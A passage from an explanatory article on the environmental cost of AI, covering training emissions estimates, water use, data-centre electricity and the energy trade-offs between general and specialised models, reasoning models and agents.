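The GPT-4 estimate depends heavily on what outsiders assume about the electricity used. Dividing 3,088 tonnes by 7,200 MWh gives 429 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same carbon intensity as in the GPT-3 estimate. If GPT-4 had trained on electricity as clean as BLOOM's, the same amount of energy would have produced about 410 tonnes. Rottenberg and colleagues compare the 3,088-tonne estimate to the emissions of about 1,900 passengers flying from Beijing to New York.

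Two estimates of the carbon emissions from training Grok 4 differ by about a factor of two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 72,816 tonnes. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that Epoch AI estimated about 154,000 tonnes, from 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Even the lower figure is more than 130 times the estimate for GPT-3.

### An early warning and its corrections

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) did much to raise public concern about these emissions. Its most quoted figures came from neural architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks to find a good design. Lakim and colleagues point out that developers of very large models rarely do this, so those figures are a poor guide to an ordinary training run.

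Google researchers led by David Patterson later argued that published studies overestimated the emissions of large models, because cleaner data centres were widely available. In 2022 they predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. The Grok 4 estimates suggest this hasn't happened for the largest runs. Google's emissions were 54% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to Rottenberg and colleagues, though that total covers the whole company.

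Strubell and colleagues were right that researchers should measure and report energy use, despite the problems with their most famous numbers. Strubell was also on the team, with Newkirk, that measured the H100 servers and found that the usual shortcut for estimating power use overstates it.

### Water, manufacturing and the total for data centres

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through power stations and chip factories. Withdrawal is all the water taken in, while consumption is the part that isn't returned, mostly because it evaporates. *Sustainable Open-Source AI* estimates that training GPT-3 consumed 2.5 to 5.6 million litres and training BLOOM 0.78 to 1.73 million. AlgeriaTech reports that Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 750 million litres.

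Comparisons can make water use hard to judge. Stanford HAI says answering users' requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year may use more water than 12 million people need to drink in that time. At two litres per person per day, that is about 9 billion litres. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that all data centres consumed about 560 billion litres in 2023, so this one model's use would be less than 2% of the total. But a data centre can strain a dry region's water supply even if its use is small by global standards.

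Manufacturing the chips also causes emissions, which the usual formula leaves out. Newkirk and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI chips in which electricity caused 90% of lifetime emissions. Counting Google's contracts to buy carbon-free power lowered that share to 70%. If manufacturing caused the rest and its emissions stayed the same, emissions from electricity must have fallen by about three quarters. Cleaner electricity therefore greatly reduces total emissions but makes manufacturing a larger share of them. For ordinary company servers, earlier studies put manufacturing's share at only 2–8%.

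The hypothetical frontier run's 120 gigawatt-hours would be about 0.03% of the electricity that data centres used in 2024. The IEA's 2025 report, which Rottenberg and colleagues summarise, estimates that total at about 415 terawatt-hours, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the agency's main scenario, data centres' electricity consumption would more than double to around 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, mostly because of AI. Their emissions would roughly double to 320 million tonnes, about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and their water consumption would reach 1,200 billion litres.

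AI's share of today's total is less certain. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York State. If they all ran at full power all year, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours, but real use is lower. The IEA found that estimates of AI's share vary widely, because data centres mix AI with other work, companies publish little about either, and studies define AI differently.

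Data centres affect some places much more than others. They use about 20% of Ireland's electricity, and nearly half of US data centre capacity is in five regions. According to the IEA, a large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction would use as much as 2 million.

### What outsiders have to guess

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's partial disclosure had a competitive downside, IT之家 reports. The disclosure gives an upper limit on training compute for most of the year's models, but estimating emissions also requires knowing which chips the company used, how efficiently it used them and where they were. The table shows how much these three unknowns could matter for a run of 10^26 operations.

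| Unknown | Low case | High case | Effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 15% | 2.3 times |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.1 (Google's average) | 1.8 (world average) | 1.6 times |
| Grid intensity, grams per kilowatt-hour | 27 (Google's site in Montreal) | 600 (United Arab Emirates) | 22 times |

The run would emit about 2,300 tonnes if every unknown took its low value, and about 196,000 if every unknown took its high value. These extremes are unlikely, partly because underused chips draw less power, but even an outsider who knows the exact compute could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Knowing where a model trained would remove most of the uncertainty.

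Accounting rules also complicate carbon estimates. A company can buy certificates for renewable electricity and count its electricity use as clean, even if its data centre was running on gas at the time. Rottenberg and colleagues note that critics of this method think real emissions from data centres could be much higher than companies report. Two correctly calculated figures for the same run can therefore differ several times over, depending on whether they are based on the local grid or the company's purchases.

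Outsiders had also generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed, McCandlish said. Such errors matter for regulation as well as for carbon estimates, because some proposed rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. According to McCandlish, a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, and since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. At the rental prices above, a final run of 10^25 operations would cost between $12 million and $56 million.

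## Does one general model use less energy than many specialised ones?

A general model uses less energy than many specialised ones only if it replaces enough training runs and people don't use it too often. For simple, well-defined tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, small specialists have used much less energy per request than general models. A popular service handles so many requests that energy per request soon matters more than the energy spent on training. The answer is less clear for harder work, where a small specialist may fail more often or no specialist may exist.

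*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) describes a trade-off between the energy used in training and in answering requests. Training one model for many tasks can take less energy than training a separate model for each. But a large model also uses more energy on every request, which can cancel the saving and eventually reverse it.

### The break-even point

Suppose k specialists take energy S each to train and s per use, while a general model takes G to train and g per use. After N uses in total, the specialists have consumed kS + sN and the general model G + gN. The general model has consumed less as long as

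N < (kS − G) / (g − s)

The formula assumes that g exceeds s and kS exceeds G. If kS is smaller than G, the specialists are ahead from the start.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 specialised models each take 5 MWh to train and 0.1 Wh per use, while one general model takes 1,000 MWh to train and 1 Wh per use. The general model saves 4,000 MWh in training but uses 0.9 Wh more each time, so the saving is used up after about 4.4 billion uses. A service with 10 million uses a day would reach that point in about 15 months, and one with a billion a day in less than five days.

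Before ChatGPT, some large companies were already using more energy to run models than to train them. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which running models accounted for 60% of Google's machine-learning energy. In Meta's figures from 2021, it accounted for about a third of the company's machine-learning emissions.

### Specialists built from a general model

Developers make most specialists today by fine-tuning an existing general model, so each new specialist adds only the energy used for fine-tuning. In the invented example, suppose all 1,000 specialists start from one small general model that took 20 MWh to train, and fine-tuning each one takes 10 kWh. The total is then 30 MWh, including the small model's training, instead of 5,000 MWh. The large general model no longer saves training energy, and would do so only if it replaced more than 98,000 specialists.

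The result is different if the specialists are fine-tuned copies of the large model. They are then as big as the general model and use about as much energy per request, and the fine-tuning uses extra energy. Specialists therefore save energy mainly when they are smaller than the general model they replace.

Fine-tuning can also use a lot of energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that turning a 32-billion-parameter base model into one that follows instructions took 5,659 kWh, while turning it into a reasoning model took 98,464 kWh, 17 times as much. Most of the reasoning model's extra energy went into generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. A specialised model trained by similar reinforcement learning could require a lot of energy for the same reason.

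Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, estimated the emissions from training 5,227 open models, each downloaded more than 5,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The total was about 60,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, give or take 24,000. Fine-tuned models caused only 7% of this, and the rest came from foundation models (general models that others build on) and standalone models.

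Fine-tuned models averaged 8 tonnes each and the others 12, which implies that only about 500 of the models, or a tenth, were fine-tuned. This suggests that their share of emissions is small mostly because there are few of them in the sample, not because fine-tuning emits very little. The standalone models may also include specialists trained from scratch, so the split doesn't separate general models from specialised ones.

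The paper's figures for emissions per unit of computation seem to have the wrong unit. They would put GPT-3's emissions at about 44,000 tonnes, 80 times the 552 tonnes the paper cites. The estimates for individual models look sounder. For example, the method gives 25 tonnes for BLOOM, whose developers reported 24.7, and 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta disclosed 8,930.

### The same tasks on general and specialised models

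Luccioni and colleagues measured how much energy 88 models used per request. They compared eight general models, from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, with specialised models on three text tasks. The table gives examples of emissions per 1,000 requests. All the models ran on the same electricity supply, so emissions are proportional to energy.

| Task | Specialists | General models |
|---|---|---|
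| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 0.32 g (a BERT model) | 2.66 g (Flan-T5-XL), 4.67 g (BLOOMz-7B) |
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | 0.70 g (a BERT model) | 2.36 g (Flan-T5-base), 2.34 g (BLOOMz-560M) |
| Summarising | 4 to 10 g | 20 to 30 g |

The paper says the general models use "orders of magnitude" more energy, but in most of these examples they use between 3 and 15 times as much, and on one set of science questions about 33 times. The researchers attribute part of the gap to how the models answer. A specialist that classifies reviews only has to score two options, while a general model has to pick the word "positive" or "negative" from its whole vocabulary. In summarising, where both kinds of model have to write, the researchers attribute the gap mostly to the models' size.

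The specialised models used about 0.018 Wh per request, averaged over the three tasks, while BLOOMz-7B used 0.104 Wh. Over a billion requests, the difference is 86,000 kWh, more than the 59,257 kWh it took to train and fine-tune BLOOMz-7B. The researchers estimate that Google Translate was handling about a billion requests a day in 2016.

These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, since the largest general model had only 11 billion parameters. The models handled one request at a time, whereas a busy service processes many together. Each server had eight GPUs and used only one, but the figures include the idle power of the other seven. The general models were also more accurate on average at classifying text, so some of the extra energy may have gone into producing better answers.

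### Choosing a smaller model

Users can save energy by choosing a smaller model, whether or not it is a specialist. *Small is Sufficient* (Da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared the best model for each of 14 kinds of task, from translation to speech recognition, with an efficient one that usually performed within 5% of it. The efficient models used 65.8% less energy on average and performed 3.9% worse.

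Many people don't use the best model, so the possible saving is smaller. The researchers estimate that if everyone using a model larger than the efficient one switched to the efficient one, the energy for using AI would fall by 27.8%, or 31.9 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. Average performance would rise by 4%, because some popular models are bigger and worse than the efficient ones. If everyone switched to the best model instead, energy use would rise by 111%.

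The estimate of 27.8% is much less certain than it looks. The researchers used downloads to measure use, although a single download might serve anyone from one student to a million customers. For models available only online they counted website visits, and for models of undisclosed size they used outside estimates. They also inferred most models' energy use from their number of parameters. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) measured 86 open models and reported that parameter count is a poor guide to energy use.

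The study is also stronger evidence for using smaller models than for using specialised ones. For text generation, for example, the efficient choice was a general chat model with 8 billion parameters instead of one with 73 billion.

### How general models got cheaper to use

Mixture-of-experts designs and distillation can reduce the energy a general model uses per request. Yang and Armour give an example of how much the choice of general model matters. Google's mixture-of-experts model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, averaged 79.5 on seven tests and used 49 Wh on a typical test. IBM's Granite-4.2-30b, with its reasoning mode on, scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh, about 27 times as much. Some of that gap comes from the reasoning, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design.

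*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, down by a factor of 33 from a year earlier. Better models and software cut the energy per prompt by a factor of 23, and keeping the machines busier cut it by a further factor of 1.4. Google credits mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, among other things, but doesn't say how much each one saved.

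BLOOMz-7B had used 0.104 Wh to write at most a dozen tokens. By 2025, a much more capable general model was answering ordinary prompts using little more than twice that energy, although the two measurements covered different things. A specialist can therefore save less energy per request in absolute terms. Specialists can also benefit from better chips and software, so the ratio between the energy used by general and specialised models may not have changed as much.

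Google's figure includes idle machines and cooling but not training. At 0.24 Wh each, 500 billion prompts would use the 120 gigawatt-hours estimated earlier for a frontier training run, which would take about 500 days at a billion prompts a day. The actual number of prompts needed is probably lower, because total energy depends on the average per prompt and 0.24 Wh is the median. Google reports the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which raises the average.

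### Reasoning and agents

Models that reason before answering write many more tokens, which can undo much of the gain in efficiency. Yang and Armour ran the same models with reasoning on and off. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, compares reasoning models with non-reasoning models of similar size, and *EdgeReasoning* (2025) does the same for small models on low-power chips.

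| Source | Models compared | Energy with reasoning, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Armour | 44 pairs, each with the same weights | 3.7 times |
| *MÖVE* | 3 to 4 billion parameters | 14.3 times |
| *MÖVE* | 27 to 32 billion parameters | 3.7 times |
| *MÖVE* | 671 to 675 billion parameters | 1.7 times |
| *EdgeReasoning* | 7 to 8 billion parameters | At least 20 times |

The small reasoning models in *EdgeReasoning* were made by distillation, so a smaller model doesn't guarantee lower energy use if it writes much longer answers. The improvement from the extra energy also varied widely. In Yang and Armour's tests, reasoning raised scores by a median of 4.5 points, but 8 of the 44 models did worse with it, partly because they reached the length limit before finishing their answers.

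Agents use even more energy because one job can involve dozens of requests, each of which includes the record of what came before. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, whose median request contained 68,000 tokens of context, compared with 750 to 1,050 for chat. The system had already processed and stored about 63,000 of those tokens, but the 5,000 new ones were still about five times as many as in a chat prompt.

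Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy used by an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model as it fixed real software problems. Each task took about 830 Wh, nearly 3,500 times as much as Google's median prompt. The comparison is unfair because the agent was the only user of its server, and the GPUs often sat idle while it ran tests. Per token written, it used 63 times as much energy as the same server did when busy with chat requests. Sharing the server couldn't remove all of that difference, because some of it comes from the agent's long context. Even if it could, a task would still take about 13 Wh, as much as 55 median prompts.

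An agent's energy use also depends on its design. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that energy use on programming tasks generally rose with the complexity of the agent's set-up. But there is little other evidence, and the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored.

### Counting failures, and tasks without a specialist

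A model that uses little energy per attempt can still be wasteful if it often fails. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes a better measure, energy per successful goal, which divides the energy used in all attempts by the number that succeed. As an invented example, suppose a small model uses 10 Wh per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, while a large one uses 30 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time. If somebody notices each failure and tries again, the small model needs 10/0.2 = 50 Wh per success and the large one needs 30/0.9, or about 33 Wh. For an easy task that both models almost always complete, the small one would use about a third as much energy as the large one.

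Nobody trains a separate model for each unusual request, such as turning a handwritten recipe into a shopping list for nine people. The break-even formula doesn't apply to these requests, because the alternative to a general model is for a person to do the work or for nobody to do it. Luccioni and colleagues accept that general models are useful for this reason, but they object to using them for well-defined tasks, such as web search and navigation, where they saw no convincing evidence that a general model was necessary.

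A service can also send common, simple requests to small specialised models and the rest to a general model. This is close to the arrangement Drexler proposed, and it avoids running a large model on requests that a small one can handle. The general model still has to be trained, though, so the specialists only reduce the energy used to answer requests.

### When cheaper use raises demand

The break-even formula treats the number of uses as fixed, but people may use a model more when each use costs less. If the energy per use halves and the number of uses triples, total energy rises by 50%. Economists call this a rebound effect. It could happen with specialised models too, but it could be larger with a general model because people can keep finding new uses for one.

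Total demand has grown while efficiency has improved. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that Google's electricity consumption kept rising from 2023 to 2024, although that total covers much more than AI. Yang and Armour point out that reasoning models' answers have also become much longer, so a fall in energy per token doesn't mean an equal fall per answer. This doesn't show that lower costs caused the growth, since the models also became more useful and companies built them into products people already had. If use would have grown anyway, better efficiency kept total consumption lower than it would have been.
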